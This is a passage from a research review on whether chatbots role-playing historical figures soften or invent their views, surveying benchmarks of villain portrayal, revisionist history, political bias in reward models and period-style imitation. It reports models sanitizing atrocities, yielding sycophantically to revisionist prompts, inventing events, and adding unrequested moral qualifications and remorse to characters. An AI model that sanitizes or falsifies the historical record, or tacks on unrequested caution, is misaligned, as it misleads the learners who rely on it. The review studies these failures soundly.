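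Invented regret is usually less misleading than an invented belief, because it implies that the person once held the opinion. The simulated Heinrich Himmler in Historical Figures Chat told users that he had come to regret his crimes, and a pupil who reads this at least learns that he committed them, while one who reads that Davis believed in freedom for all learns the opposite of the truth.

*PRISON*, a 2025 study of how models behave in criminal scenarios, found that OpenAI's GPT-4o often refused at once when the harmful intent was explicit. When the intent was only implied, it played along at first, then added moral qualifications over several turns and ended with lines such as "I would prefer to admit responsibility and seek help". The older GPT-3.5 Turbo often produced the deceptive content in both cases. If the model were playing a real person who never confessed, this kind of remorse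 would be a false attribution. The study treats safety training as only a plausible explanation for the contrast, and the two models differ in many other ways.

### Heroes, egoists and villains

The largest test of whether models portray bad people as too good uses fictional characters. In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) hypothesized that safety training conflicts with playing a convincing villain. They took scenes from an existing collection of role-play material and had Gemini 2.5 Pro assign each character to one of four moral levels. From highest to lowest, the levels are moral paragons, such as Jean Valjean in *Les Misérables*; flawed but good characters; egoists, who put their own interests first without necessarily wishing harm; and villains, such as Joffrey Baratheon, the sadistic boy king in *Game of Thrones*. Villains made up only 2.6% of the full collection,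 so the researchers built a balanced test of 800 characters, 200 from each level, in 325 scenes.

Each model received a character profile and a scene, with an instruction to perform as an expert actor. A language model then listed every place where the performance departed from the profile and rated each lapse from 1 (minor) to 5 (severe). The score was:

S = 5 − 0.5D − 0.1Dₘ + 0.15T

D is the sum of the ratings, Dₘ is the highest single rating, and T is the number of turns the character spoke. The last term compensates for longer performances having more chances for lapses. A character with three lapses, rated 1, 2 and 3, over ten turns would score 5 − 3 − 0.3 + 1.5, or 3.2.

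Averaged over all the models, paragons scored 3.21, flawed but good characters 3.14, egoists 2.71 and villains 2.62. The largest drop, 0.43 points, was between flawed but good characters and egoists. Scores fell by only another 0.09 from egoists to villains, so the models apparently had more trouble portraying selfishness than adding malice to it.

Yi and colleagues checked whether their instructions had produced the pattern. Villains scored 2.61 when the researchers told the model "You are" the character and 2.60 when they told it that it was playing the role, and scores declined similarly across the levels with both wordings. They also compared seven models with step-by-step reasoning switched on and off. With reasoning on, the paragons' score stayed at 3.23 and the other scores fell slightly, with the villains' dropping from 2.59 to 2.57.

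A low score doesn't necessarily mean the model made a villain too nice. In one scene, Maeve, a manipulative fairy queen, tries to talk her way into the tower of Erawan, a paranoid king. Claude Opus 4.1 turned this contest of wits into a shouting match, with Maeve hurling insults and Erawan making physical threats. The judge deducted 16 points, but the scene flattered neither character. Yi and colleagues describe this swap of scheming for crude aggression as a common failure. The score measures how far a performance strays from the character's profile but not in which direction, so no one can calculate a flattery skew from it.

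Hypocrisy, deceit and selfishness were the hardest villainous traits for the models to portray. Some openly violent characters were easy, such as Francis Begbie, the pub brawler in *Trainspotting*. Davis defended slavery in speeches and in print, so an accurate portrayal of him needs to show little scheming. The simulated Henry Ford, who talks about free speech, is closer to the type that was hard to portray.

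### Is safety training to blame?

Yi and colleagues think safety training makes models worse at playing villains, citing Anthropic's Claude models, which have a reputation for strong safety training. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1 came tenth and sixteenth out of 18 entries at playing villains, although both ranked near the top of Chatbot Arena for general conversation. But DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Max took the two lowest places, and Claude's reputation doesn't show how much safety training the models have had.

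Some of the detailed results also fit the explanation badly. Paragons described as loyal received an average penalty of 3.43, higher than the 3.39 for manipulative villains, even though no safety training discourages loyalty. The gap between paragons and villains is also small enough for the scoring method to matter. It is little more than one point of deductions per character, and a villain who spoke four fewer turns than a paragon would lose 0.6 points through the length term alone.

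The biggest gap in the argument is that it doesn't compare the models with untuned versions of themselves. Villains may be harder to write, since many of them want one thing and say another, so a base model might fail with them too. The judge was also a language model, and could have been worse at recognising a good portrayal of a villain than of a hero. Finally, a model playing a villain from a novel has a profile to copy, but it has to remember a historical figure's record.

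Jun, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents*, supply part of the missing comparison. They wrote detailed profiles for 211 characters, about half from films, television dramas and animation and half newly invented, and GPT-4o classified 106 as moral and 105 as immoral. All five openly available models tested did worse at playing the immoral characters. Whether a character was already famous made little difference. The moral content of the profile mattered more than who the character was. When the researchers kept a good character's basic personal details but rewrote the rest of the profile to make the character bad, scores for scenes with several characters fell by about 20 points. Making a bad character good in the same way raised those scores by two to three points.

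They also tested a model after it had learned to imitate example answers, and again after preference training with DPO. Each scene had three characters and counted as immoral if at least two of them were immoral.

| Score | Moral, before DPO | Immoral, before DPO | Moral, after DPO | Immoral, after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity to the character | 15.88 | 13.44 | 16.67 | 7.01 |
| Human-likeness | 10.78 | 6.02 | 13.53 | 6.32 |
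| Quality of the story | 32.45 | 26.66 | 46.08 | 39.95 |

DPO made the stories much better, but it nearly halved fidelity in the immoral scenes, while fidelity in the moral scenes stayed about the same. This is the strongest evidence so far that preference training itself makes immoral characters harder for models to play. Jun and colleagues narrowed the gap without retraining by amplifying the parts of the profile that the model was underusing as it wrote, which suggests that training had suppressed the ability instead of erasing it.

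The result is limited evidence about Davis. Immoral scenes were already less human-like and worse as stories before DPO, so preference training can't account for the whole difference. Preference data often mixes judgments about helpfulness, style and safety, and the comparison doesn't show which of them caused the decline. GPT-4o was the judge, and the researchers, like Yi and colleagues, scored fidelity without recording whether the unfaithful characters had become kinder.

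### When the prompt spells out the character

Current models can play unpleasant people, at least when the prompt describes those people fully. In *ANIMASK*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) stopped 40 stories partway through, gave six models from 2026 a detailed description of each character, and had the models act out the rest. At each of 3,846 decisions, the same model also chose again with the character's personality removed from the prompt. A judge rated every action on a five-point scale from yielding to crossing a line by means such as force, threats or deception.

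About three-quarters of the time, the model without the personality made a choice that the character might have made. When the two differed, the model was more often the cautious one. Characters whose cards called for crossing a line did something milder 20% of the time, compared with at most 3% for characters whose cards called for pressing their case at most. Part of that difference comes from the scale, because a character who should take the most extreme action can only err on the mild side. Even without the personality, the models crossed a line at 66% of these points, so their caution was limited.

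Interviews are a closer parallel to asking Davis about slavery. Zhang and colleagues interviewed the characters at intervals during each story, and their answers matched their cards well, with average scores between 87 and 96 out of 100. Isolde Varne, whose card placed her own supremacy above any moral restraint, affirmed this in every interview. She then backed away from a forceful act that her card called for, as the model also did when it wasn't given her personality. If historical personas behaved the same way, a simulated Davis would defend slavery when asked and soften only in his actions.

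*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) provides similar counter-evidence. GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and Qwen3 filled in a standard moral questionnaire while playing eight toxic characters, including a fanatical preacher obsessed with purity. Their answers consistently scored low on care and fairness. Choosing a number on a questionnaire is easier than composing a bigot's speech, but these safety-trained models did not make every character humane.

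The results differ when the prompt gives only a few details about a real person. In *Limited ability of LLMs to simulate human psychological behaviours*, Petrov, Serapio-García and Rentfrow (2024) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answer personality questions as 1,000 people who had taken part in a BBC survey. The prompts gave details such as age, occupation, income and number of children. Both models tended to give answers that make a person look good, with high agreeableness and conscientiousness and low neuroticism, and the distribution of their answers was quite different from that of the human respondents. When GPT-4 instead received four or five sentences of personal description, its answers looked much more like people's.

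A user who types "You are Jefferson Davis" gives the model only a name, so where the model recalls little about Davis, its own habits can fill the gap. This would explain how models could play both a vile Isolde and a repentant Himmler, although the models that Petrov and colleagues tested are long obsolete and nobody asked them about moral opinions. If this explanation is right, adding a page of Davis's speeches to the prompt should remove most of the softening.

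### Which way the habits lean

If a model fills the gaps with its own habits, the direction of those habits matters. In 2023 Santurkar and colleagues compared language models' answers with American opinion polls. They found that base models tended to lean right and moved left after further training, according to *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024). Fulay and colleagues looked for a source of this shift in reward models. They had GPT-3.5 write 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements on matching topics. Three public reward models each gave the left-leaning statements higher average scores.

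These reward models' left-leaning biases on animal rights and climate change were among their strongest, but on taxes they scored right-leaning statements higher. People already falsely credit Abraham Lincoln with a remark in favour of animal rights. A reward model that scores such statements highly might also give high scores to responses in which Lincoln makes them.

The lean may not come from raters' politics. Fulay and colleagues also trained reward models only to tell true statements from false ones, starting from base models and removing the little political content they found in the data. These reward models still scored left-leaning statements higher in 11 of 12 cases, and the researchers could not fully explain why.

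Later work suggests that "left-leaning" is too simple a description. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) compared the scores of seven reward models with the survey answers of 60 groups of Americans. The models agreed most with people from the South and people with less formal education, and neither group is known for progressive opinions. Some of the models also favoured stereotyped answers, such as that a Muslim rather than a Christian had planted a bomb, when the text didn't indicate who had. Adding instructions to the prompt did not correct the models' biases. Elle's results don't contradict the earlier ones, because preferring one of two political statements is a different task from matching the distribution of a group's poll answers. But they make it hard to argue that reward models always push towards humane opinions.

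Some of the lean comes from pretraining. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. Among one-word answers to the question of what is the greatest thing ever, a Gemma-based reward model scored versions of "Love" highest and a Llama-based one scored versions of "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data. The researchers found the same difference in the base models. In their own training runs, about 100,000 comparisons removed most of the gap between Llama and Gemma, but a gap between Qwen and the other two remained. A developer who sees a model move in some moral direction during preference training could therefore be partly wrong to attribute the change to the raters.

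A political lean is also different from moral flattery. Henry Ford fought trade unions until 1941, so a chatbot that portrayed him as their friend would be wrong, but whether this flattered him would depend on the reader's politics. Almost any reader would agree that a chatbot flattered him if it denied his antisemitism.

None of these studies scored opinions attributed to a named person. A reward model receives both the prompt and the reply, so it could in principle learn that a defence of slavery is the right answer when the speaker is Jefferson Davis. But raters have probably compared few replies in which the right answer was a bigot's sincere opinion, and general preferences may dominate where examples are scarce. Researchers could check by scoring a humane sentence and a hateful one in three settings: as the assistant's own opinion, as the words of a simulated Davis, and as a report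 of what Davis believed. If the humane sentence outscored the hateful one by the same margin in all three, the reward model's preference would not depend on who is supposed to hold the opinion.

### Speaking as someone and speaking about them

A safety-trained model can answer "What did Jefferson Davis think about slavery?" more easily than "You are Jefferson Davis. What do you think about slavery?" In the third person, the model can report that Davis defended slavery without writing a hateful sentence, and it can condemn his view in its own voice. When playing Davis, it has to voice the defence, leave it out, or contradict the record. Both prompts that Yi and colleagues compared asked the model to play a role, so their check doesn't test this difference.

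Role-play also makes it awkward for a model to abstain. If a user asks about Lincoln's view of a subject he never mentioned, a third-person answer can explain that the record is silent. Lincoln himself would have known what he thought, so a simulated Lincoln who says that his surviving papers don't settle the matter has broken character. Staying in character therefore pushes the model to produce an opinion. Role-play also changes what counts as accurate, because a model can portray a liar accurately by repeating his lies, but a third-person answer that states them as fact is wrong.

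These are good reasons to expect more invented opinions in role-play, but the studies described here did not ask the same questions, with documented answers, about the same people in both role-play and the third person. Third-person answers can also be false, since a model can repeat a legend about Lincoln or accept a false premise about him in either form.

*Chronologic* (2026) avoids part of the problem by leaving its characters unnamed. Models answer as, for example, an American fashion writer in the 1870s, and the benchmark checks whether the answer is accurate, fits the writer's social position and matches the style of the period. An error misrepresents a kind of person without harming or improving any individual's reputation. Using a modern model is still a problem, and *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* tentatively concluded that reliable simulation may require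 pretraining on prose from the period.

The Anne Frank chatbot is the best-known case of role-play going wrong in a school product, but it fits the safety-training explanation only loosely. Training a model to avoid hateful speech would not obviously make it protect the Nazis from a victim's blame. The bot turned away from the question of blame and asked how understanding history could help build a more tolerant world. Henrik Schönemann, the historian who tested it, said it "violates every premise of Holocaust-education" and, according to Wilkins, called it a kind of grave-robbing. The bot may have steered away from conflict and distress generally, as a product for children might. SchoolAI blamed the role-play instructions, which also required the bot to keep to a lesson's theme, and said it had found nothing in its prompts that would directly minimise historical events. Teachers also told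 the company they wanted its bots to stay on topic and redirect pupils who strayed.

The Anne Frank bot's original answer left something out, but the corrected one comes closer to inventing a belief. The company published the corrected answer to show that it had fixed the problem. After naming Bergen-Belsen and the Nazi regime, the answer reads, "Despite the tragedy, I believed in the goodness of people." Frank wrote in her diary in July 1944, while she was still in hiding, that people are good at heart. The police arrested her about three weeks later, and no writing of hers from the camps survives. Placing the belief after an account of her death implies that it outlasted Auschwitz and Bergen-Belsen, which nobody can know.

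### Words that somebody chose

Organisations decide what some simulated figures say and do, and in those cases training doesn't explain the result. Axelrod's *Is AI Enhancing or Denigrating Holocaust Content?* describes a 23-second AI-generated clip, released by the World Jewish Congress in June 2025, in which Anne Frank smiles, looks down and starts to write. People can object to the smile, but they know who decided to publish it. A museum that writes a monologue for a simulated Lincoln is responsible, as a playwright would be, if the monologue makes him too modern, and anyone can compare the script with the sources.

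Most school products fall somewhere between a script and free role-play. The company or a teacher writes instructions, and the model composes the replies. Micah Miner, who directs instructional technology for a school district near Chicago, feared that bots could reflect the biases of the people who program them, and gave the example of a James Madison programmed by a left-leaning Democrat (Education Week, 2023). Humy.ai restricts the replies. It says on *Social Studies AI Platform for K-12 Teachers* that every quotation in its university product comes from a real document and links to the page. That would prevent invented quotations, but a product could still flatter Ford by quoting only his apology.

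It is hard to trace a flattering answer from a commercial app to its cause, because the app may include instructions that users normally can't see. A line such as "keep the conversation positive" could make the simulated Davis repent even if neither safety training nor raters had any such effect. Researchers who want to know what training does need to write the whole prompt themselves and give the same one to every model they compare.

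## What studies have measured in answers about the past

Several research teams have put identical prompts about the past to many models and scored the answers. No published study appears to have asked models what named historical figures believed, checked the answers against the figures' own words, and counted flattering and damaging errors separately. The existing studies cover accounts of events, descriptions of politicians and imitations of period prose, so they provide only indirect evidence about whether chatbots misreport the opinions of figures such as Henry Ford or Abraham Lincoln.

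### Softened accounts of events

The most direct measurements concern the first part of the complaint, that chatbots make false claims about the past. *Do LLMs Rewrite History?* introduced HistoricalMisinfo, a set of 500 events from 45 countries and regions that governments or political movements have misrepresented. For each event, the researchers wrote a factual account and a revisionist one. In 1957, for example, a waste tank exploded near Kyshtym in the Soviet Union and spread radiation across the Urals. The factual account describes contaminated villages and a cover-up, while the revisionist one repeats the official claim that any accident was small.

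The researchers asked five models about every event in 11 ways, including a plain question and requests for a textbook chapter, a museum label and a social media post. A second set of prompts openly pushed for the revisionist version. Three language models judged by majority vote whether each answer was closer to the factual account.

| Model | Non-factual answers, neutral prompts | Non-factual answers, revisionist prompts |
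|---|---|---|
| Grok-3-mini | 10.6% | 83.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.9% | 94.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 21.4% | 96.3% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 31.6% | 96.9% |

The judges also graded each failure under the neutral prompts. Sanitization was the most common kind, at 54.5% of GPT-4.1-mini's failures and 44.3% of Mistral's. A sanitized answer might call a genocide "population displacement during conflict". False balance, which means treating the two accounts as equally valid, made up a larger share of Grok-3-mini's failures than of the other models'. Endorsement of the revisionist account was rare. Combining the figures shows that GPT-4.1-mini sanitized about 6% of all its answers and endorsed the revisionist account in about 0.1%, while Mistral sanitized about 14% and endorsed it in about 1.3%.

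Failure rates varied widely with the format requested. They were highest for social media posts, museum labels, debates and commemorative speeches, and lowest for fact checks, structured records and textbook chapters. A conversation with a simulated Ford is more like a speech than a fact check, so these results fit the suspicion that role-play makes failures more likely. The rate for debates may overstate the problem, because those prompts asked for a paragraph on each side and the judges failed answers that didn't endorse the right one.

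Some of the failures look like guessing. Answers about Guinea failed 38% of the time, compared with 11% for Germany and 12% for Russia and the Soviet Union. The researchers suggest that models have seen too little good English-language material on some countries. One prompt asked for a museum label about a significant Soviet industrial accident in 1957, without naming Kyshtym. The model invented a dam burst that swept away villages and killed hundreds, which made Soviet industry look no better than the real accident did.

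HistoricalMisinfo can't show whether errors in general lean towards the flattering side, because its judges were instructed to penalize death tolls lower than the one in the factual account, but not higher ones. An answer that doubled the number of victims could therefore pass. This rule is sensible for catching atrocity denial, but it is part of the reason softening predominates among the recorded errors.

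There are also reasons to treat the breakdown of failures as rough. The three judges gave the same grade only 59% of the time. When five graduate students in language technology checked 30 answers, the judges' pass-or-fail verdicts matched the students' majority in 86% of cases. No historian helped write the accounts, and the entry for Guinea's Cultural Revolution dates it to 1960 in its title but 1968 in its factual account.

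The study provides little evidence for the third part of the complaint, that preference training is to blame. The researchers connect the jump under revisionist prompts with sycophancy and see it as a weakness of safety training. But a model that writes a patriotic speech on request may simply be following instructions, and the study included no base models to show whether training made the models more compliant. All five models are also small or old by late-2026 standards. Mistral's high failure rate under neutral prompts may mean only that a model with seven billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) stores less historical information.

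### Admiring descriptions of politicians

A chatbot can also make people look better through its tone. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators*, measured this for 3,991 people with some political relevance, most of them politicians or soldiers. They gave 19 models prompts such as "Tell me about Edward Snowden" in whichever of the United Nations' six official languages each model supported. In a new conversation, they showed each model its own description, presented as the work of an unnamed "someone", and asked it to rate what the writer probably thought of the person, with five options from "very negative" to "very positive". They used this indirect method because models refused many direct requests for a moral evaluation.

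They then labelled each person with political tags, such as support for human rights or for centralised government, and compared average ratings. The ratings varied with the developer's home region. Western models were relatively favourable to people associated with equality, minority groups and human rights, while models from Arab countries were relatively unfavourable to them. American models prompted in English rated Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists higher than Chinese models prompted in Chinese did, and rated Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders lower.

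Models from the same country also differed. Google's Gemini was the American model most favourable to people with progressive causes, while xAI's Grok favoured those who stood for national sovereignty and central authority. The models from OpenAI and Anthropic were closer to Grok, and Meta's were closer to Gemini. In China, Alibaba's model was more favourable than others to people associated with sustainability and disadvantaged groups, while Baidu's was more favourable to economic planners. These models date from 2024, so the differences may have changed since.

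The language of the prompt also changed the ratings. English, French and Spanish prompts produced similar patterns, with relatively high ratings for people linked to peace, equality and the environment. Chinese prompts produced low ratings for critics of the Chinese state. *A Cross-Lingual Analysis of Bias in Large Language Models Using Romanian History* (2025) found similar instability in claims about events. Models answered questions on complex topics differently in Romanian, Hungarian and Russian, and their positions also varied with the question's format and between identical runs. Asking a model about Lincoln once, in English, is therefore not a reliable way to learn what it usually attributes to him.

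How favourable a description is doesn't show whether it is accurate. Nicholas Winton organised the rescue of hundreds of mostly Jewish children from Czechoslovakia before the Second World War. Every model rated its description of him "very positive" in every language, and an accurate description would almost certainly get the same rating. A description of Ford could claim in a neutral tone that he never published anything against Jews, and the study would probably not have caught the error. The researchers had GPT-4o compare each description with the person's Wikipedia summary, but it only had to judge whether the two "vaguely" referred to the same person, and years and places didn't need to match, so an invented opinion would usually pass.

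The ratings also don't separate how favorably a model writes from how favorably it rates, because each model rated its own descriptions. The German model Teuken, for instance, tended to answer "very negative", which may reflect how it rated texts more than how it wrote them. Having a single model rate all the descriptions would have avoided this. The sample also poorly matches the complaint about chatbots, since it includes living people and leaves out everyone born before 1850, such as Lincoln and Jefferson Davis.

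Buyl and colleagues do offer evidence about the second part of the complaint, the lean. If models praised everyone by the same modern liberal standard, the ratings wouldn't differ so much between models from Beijing and models from California. Which people a model flatters seems to depend partly on who made it. This could still result from preference training, because companies in different countries hire different raters and give them different instructions. The effect of language is harder to explain that way. A model's overall training is the same whichever language the user types in, so the difference probably comes partly from what people have written in each language. Buyl and colleagues did not try to identify the causes, mainly because most developers publish too little about how they build their models.

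### Writing like it's 1914

The simulated Davis of 2023 sounded like a modern politician, and other imitations of the past have also sounded too modern. Ted Underwood, Laura Nelson and Matthew Wilkens measured this problem in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*. They gave GPT-4o paragraphs from books published between 1905 and 1914, told it the date, and asked it to continue in the same style. One paragraph, from 1913, led up to the use of cold light in photography. GPT-4o wrote that cold light had "revolutionized the approach to capturing images" and went on to discuss wildlife and candid photography.

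A model trained to predict when a text was published most often placed GPT-4o's continuations in the twenty-first century. The researchers compared the spread of predicted dates with the spread for the real books, using a measure on which zero means no difference. GPT-4o scored 0.310 with one example of period prose and 0.350 with 20, so more examples didn't help. GPT-1914, a small model trained only on books from 1880 to 1914, scored 0.006. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.002 after the researchers trained it further on about 2,000 period passages.

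Imitating the style of a period is easier than reproducing its views, so the researchers also chose 250 passages on subjects that people now see differently. In the early twentieth century, for example, Alsace belonged to Germany, medical writers often blamed beri-beri on a fungus, and descriptions of places outside Europe often made racial generalisations. The researchers asked the models questions that these passages could answer, and three experts judged whether each reply was plausible for a writer in 1914. The experts accepted 48% of GPT-4o-mini's replies and 64% of GPT-4o's. Further training on about 200 of the passages, which cost $29.50, raised GPT-4o-mini's figure to 80%. Even GPT-4o's 64% was generous, because the experts didn't penalize phrases that revealed later knowledge, such as "in 1914, it is not yet known that", which appeared in up to a fifth of some models' replies.

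The experts found this work hard. They often had to look things up, and they reached the same verdict only 79% of the time, which is moderate agreement after correcting for chance. They had trouble judging attitudes as well as facts. The researchers asked, "How ethnocentric is ethnocentric enough to be plausible for 1914?" Anyone who wants to measure flattery has the same problem. Graders who rely on their sense of the period will count any opinion kinder than they expected as a flattering error, so a grader who thinks every writer in 1914 was a bigot will mark a tolerant one as a mistake. Testing documented opinions avoids this, because the grader can look up what the person wrote.

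In an easier task, a second group of experts saw four answers to the same question and had to pick the one from a real period source. They chose correctly 56% of the time. They picked the answer from the further-trained GPT-4o-mini in 30% of cases, GPT-4o in 10%, and the ordinary GPT-4o-mini in 4%. The extra training produced answers that fooled experts fairly often, but the experts could still tell the difference more often than not.

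These results loosely support the first part of the complaint, since a 2024 model often gave people of 1914 words and ideas they wouldn't have had. They don't show that the errors were flattering, because the experts recorded whether an answer was implausible but not whether it was too kind. A modern explanation of beri-beri, for example, doesn't make anyone look more virtuous.

A couple of hundred passages can't teach a model very much about 1914, so the gain from further training probably came from knowledge GPT-4o-mini already had but didn't show in its usual way of answering. That way of answering could come from preference training, from the example answers that models learn to imitate beforehand, or from the large amount of recent text in pretraining. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens didn't test which.

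### From too modern to too old-fashioned

In September 2026 the same three researchers and four colleagues released a much larger test, *Chronologic*. It has 866 questions about English-language writing from 1831 to 1930, based on 187 texts that include diaries, trial records and the autobiography of a formerly enslaved man. Nearly all the right answers come from those texts. Each answer should fit a context given in the question, because people in 1876 disagreed with one another as much as people do now. Some contexts describe only a kind of writer, and others name a little-known author.

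One question asks how central Thomas Babington Macaulay, a British politician, was to Western education in India. The model has to answer as Baman Das Basu, an Indian physician and nationalist, might have in 1922. Basu's book credited Indians and pointed out that the Hindu College was much older than Macaulay's memorandum on education. One of the wrong answers comes from an 1882 colonial government report that called Macaulay's role decisive, so a model that gave the official British view of the period would misrepresent Basu.

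This comes close to testing models on a named person's documented opinion. But the team left out famous and much-quoted authors so that models would be unlikely to have memorised the answers. That is good practice for a benchmark, but it removes the people whose reputations might distort a model's answers. The published scores also combine questions like this one with other requests, such as for a line of dialogue from a novel.

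For 520 of the questions, a language model compares the answer with the authentic one, without knowing which is which, and passes the answer if it is at least as good. Answers to the other 346 questions, which include all those that ask for original prose or verse, can receive partial credit. The judge compares each answer with several others, some authentic and some wrong to varying degrees, and the Bradley-Terry formula used for reward models converts its wins and losses into a score. The team set the scale so that authentic passages would average 90 out of 100. In one question, an American army engineer in 1861 has to say whether rifled guns will replace smooth-bore ones. GPT-4o wrote that both would coexist "until rifled technology matures further" and scored about 16, probably because the phrase shows knowledge of what happened later.

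Six people compared 90 pairs of answers to check the partial-credit scores. They agreed with the automatic ranking 69% of the time, about as often as they agreed with one another. The table shows results for some of the models. The generation score covers original writing, and the knowledge score covers facts, inferences, and questions that the model should decline. The dating error comes from a separate model that estimates when a text was written, and a positive number means the answers sounded too recent.

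| Model | Generation score | Knowledge score | Average dating error, in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.0 | 65.0 | +79.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 44.0 | 68.9 | +27.5 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 60.9 | 98.2 | +14.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 66.6 | 94.4 | +6.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.0 | 93.1 | −1.9 |
| GPT-5.6 | 71.7 | 92.3 | +6.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 71.4 | 96.1 | +4.0 |

GPT-4o's modern voice has almost disappeared from the newest models. The dating error measures only wording, so it could miss present-day opinions expressed in perfect Victorian prose. But the generation score, which also depends on whether an answer fits its social context, has nearly tripled. The newer models do use the contexts. When the team shuffled them so that each question came with the wrong one, GPT-5.4's generation score fell from 68.0 to 54.3. Findings about GPT-4o, and especially about the GPT-3 apps of 2023, are therefore a poor guide to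 how current models portray the past.

The newest models are still well short of 90. When the team read the answers, they found that models tend to "overplay and caricature" the features of old prose that depart from present-day social norms. Characters in nineteenth-century novels say "thee" and "thou" when they shouldn't, and women can become exaggeratedly pious. A modernizing bias would not produce these faults, since a model that gave everyone modern attitudes would make the women less pious than the real ones.

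The team based this observation on reading the answers and didn't count how often models exaggerated or erred the other way. Exaggerating archaic language, such as "thee" and "thou", is also different from exaggerating moral failings. Even so, specialists made this judgment about some of the best models available, commercial assistants that have almost certainly had preference training. It is good evidence against the broad complaint that such training makes every voice from the past sound enlightened.

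This is weaker evidence about famous people. A model asked to write as a woman of 1850 draws on a stereotype of the period, but when asked to write as Abraham Lincoln, it draws on his reputation. If models exaggerate whatever is most distinctive in the description they receive, they could make an anonymous Victorian too prim and Lincoln too saintly for the same reason. That would not explain the 2023 portrayal of Davis as freedom-loving. Researchers could look for such exaggeration by asking a model the same questions about slavery twice, having it answer once as "a senator from Mississippi in 1860" and once as Davis, who was one.

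*Chronologic* also has 62 questions that the supposed writer could not have answered. For instance, one asks for the main advantage of the ferrite rod antenna from the perspective of a 1924 radio handbook, although nobody made such antennas until the 1940s. These questions resemble the anachronistic ones that people ask about historical figures' opinions, but they are about facts, and the prompts included a reminder that most users don't give, that models could reply "insufficient information". Gemini 3.7 Flash lost so few points on the knowledge score, which includes these questions, that it must have averaged more than 90% on them. Current models can evidently recognise an anachronism when prompted to look for one.

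They can also recognise many of their own bad imitations. The team asked models to choose between authentic answers and their own answers that had scored less than half marks. Models with step-by-step reasoning chose the authentic answer 71% to 84% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Ignorance of the period therefore can't fully explain the weak answers. Because the judges were versions of Claude, the team did not score any of Anthropic's models, so these results may not hold for them.

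### Models trained only on old text

A vintage model is trained only on text from before a cut-off date, so it can't reproduce opinions that people formed later. Talkie, one of the largest, has a cut-off date of 1930. According to Yakura and colleagues, it has 13 billion parameters and was trained on books, newspapers, journals, patents and court decisions. Its makers scanned these with conventional text-recognition software because newer AI tools can insert present-day facts into old documents.

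*Chronologic* tested Talkie in two ways, with very different results. The first test measured how much probability a model assigned to the authentic answer compared with the wrong ones. The base version of Talkie ranked the authentic answer highest on 24.9% of the questions that ask for original writing, compared with 13.6% for a sister model of the same size trained on web text and 8.8% for Qwen 2.5 72B, a much larger modern model. No model did well, but Talkie, the vintage model, was the best at predicting what people of the time were likely to write.

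In the second test, the models wrote their own answers. The version of Talkie tuned for conversation had a generation score of 32.9, higher than GPT-4o's but less than half of GPT-6 Astra's. Its answers sounded about 13 years too recent, perhaps because more of its training text comes from the later decades. Tuning also reduced Talkie's accuracy on knowledge questions in the probability test, from 44.0% to 25.1%.

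*Chronologic* suggests that the first plausible historical chatbots may be modern models that reflect on how the past differs from the present, rather than models kept ignorant of the present. It links this idea to Gadamer's fusion of horizons.

Training only on old text would not rule out flattery, because it would exclude only the legends that arose later. Davis's memoir and the line that Hall wrote for Voltaire were both in print well before 1930, so a model like Talkie could repeat them.

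### Quotations and a simulated Jefferson

In *Attribution Bias in Large Language Models*, Berman, Chang and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models thousands of quotations and asked who had written them. Even GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet named the right author only about a quarter of the time, though they might have done better if the researchers hadn't switched off their step-by-step reasoning. All the models did better with more famous authors, and they recognised white and male authors more often than others of similar fame. Models sometimes left out the name of an author they could identify. For example, GPT-5.1 named Alice Walker when asked who wrote a quotation of hers, but didn't mention her when asked to summarise the context in which it was written.

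The study bears on the first part of the complaint, since a wrong name is a false attribution. But Berman and colleagues gave models people's real words and asked who wrote them, whereas someone who asks a chatbot about Lincoln already has the name and wants his opinion. They looked at how errors varied with the race and gender of the real authors, not at whom the models named instead. Their data might still show whether the models tended to credit humane remarks by obscure people to Gandhi or Martin Luther King, and cruel ones to Stalin, which would add to the drift of quotations that people began.

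*AI Founding Fathers* (2025) had models write arguments in the voices of figures such as Thomas Jefferson and compared them on structure, depth, support and rhetoric. In one comparison, the winning argument had Jefferson oppose annexing foreign peoples by force and describe the stakes as "the difference between self-government and subjugation". The argument received praise in the evaluation for its nuanced understanding of republican principles. None of the four criteria covers whether Jefferson held this opinion, and one of his letters gives reason to doubt that he did. In August 1812, soon after the United States had gone to war with Britain, he wrote to newspaper editor William Duane that acquiring Canada as far as Quebec that year would be "a mere matter of marching".

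## Comparing models before and after preference training

To find out whether preference training makes a model flatter historical figures, researchers have to compare copies of the model saved just before and just after that training, because those copies differ only in the training between them. Chatbots from different companies also differ in their training text, size, example answers, raters and hidden instructions, and any of these could explain why one portrays Jefferson Davis more kindly than another.

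Nobody appears to have made this comparison for the opinions of historical figures. Two studies from 2026 made it for sycophancy, and most of their methods would work here too.

### Models with a public training history

Developers call these saved copies checkpoints. Many companies release none, and others release only a base model and a finished assistant. Comparing those two doesn't isolate the effect of preference training, because the finished assistant has also been trained to imitate example answers and has often gone through other reinforcement learning.

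One of the most complete public sets belongs to Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe how Ai2 built the models and released every stage, along with the data. The table lists the main stages for the chat version and what it would suggest if flattery first rose there. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

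| Checkpoint | Training just completed | Likely source of a rise in flattery |
|---|---|---|
| Early base model | Up to 5.9 trillion tokens of general text | Legends in the text, or guessing |
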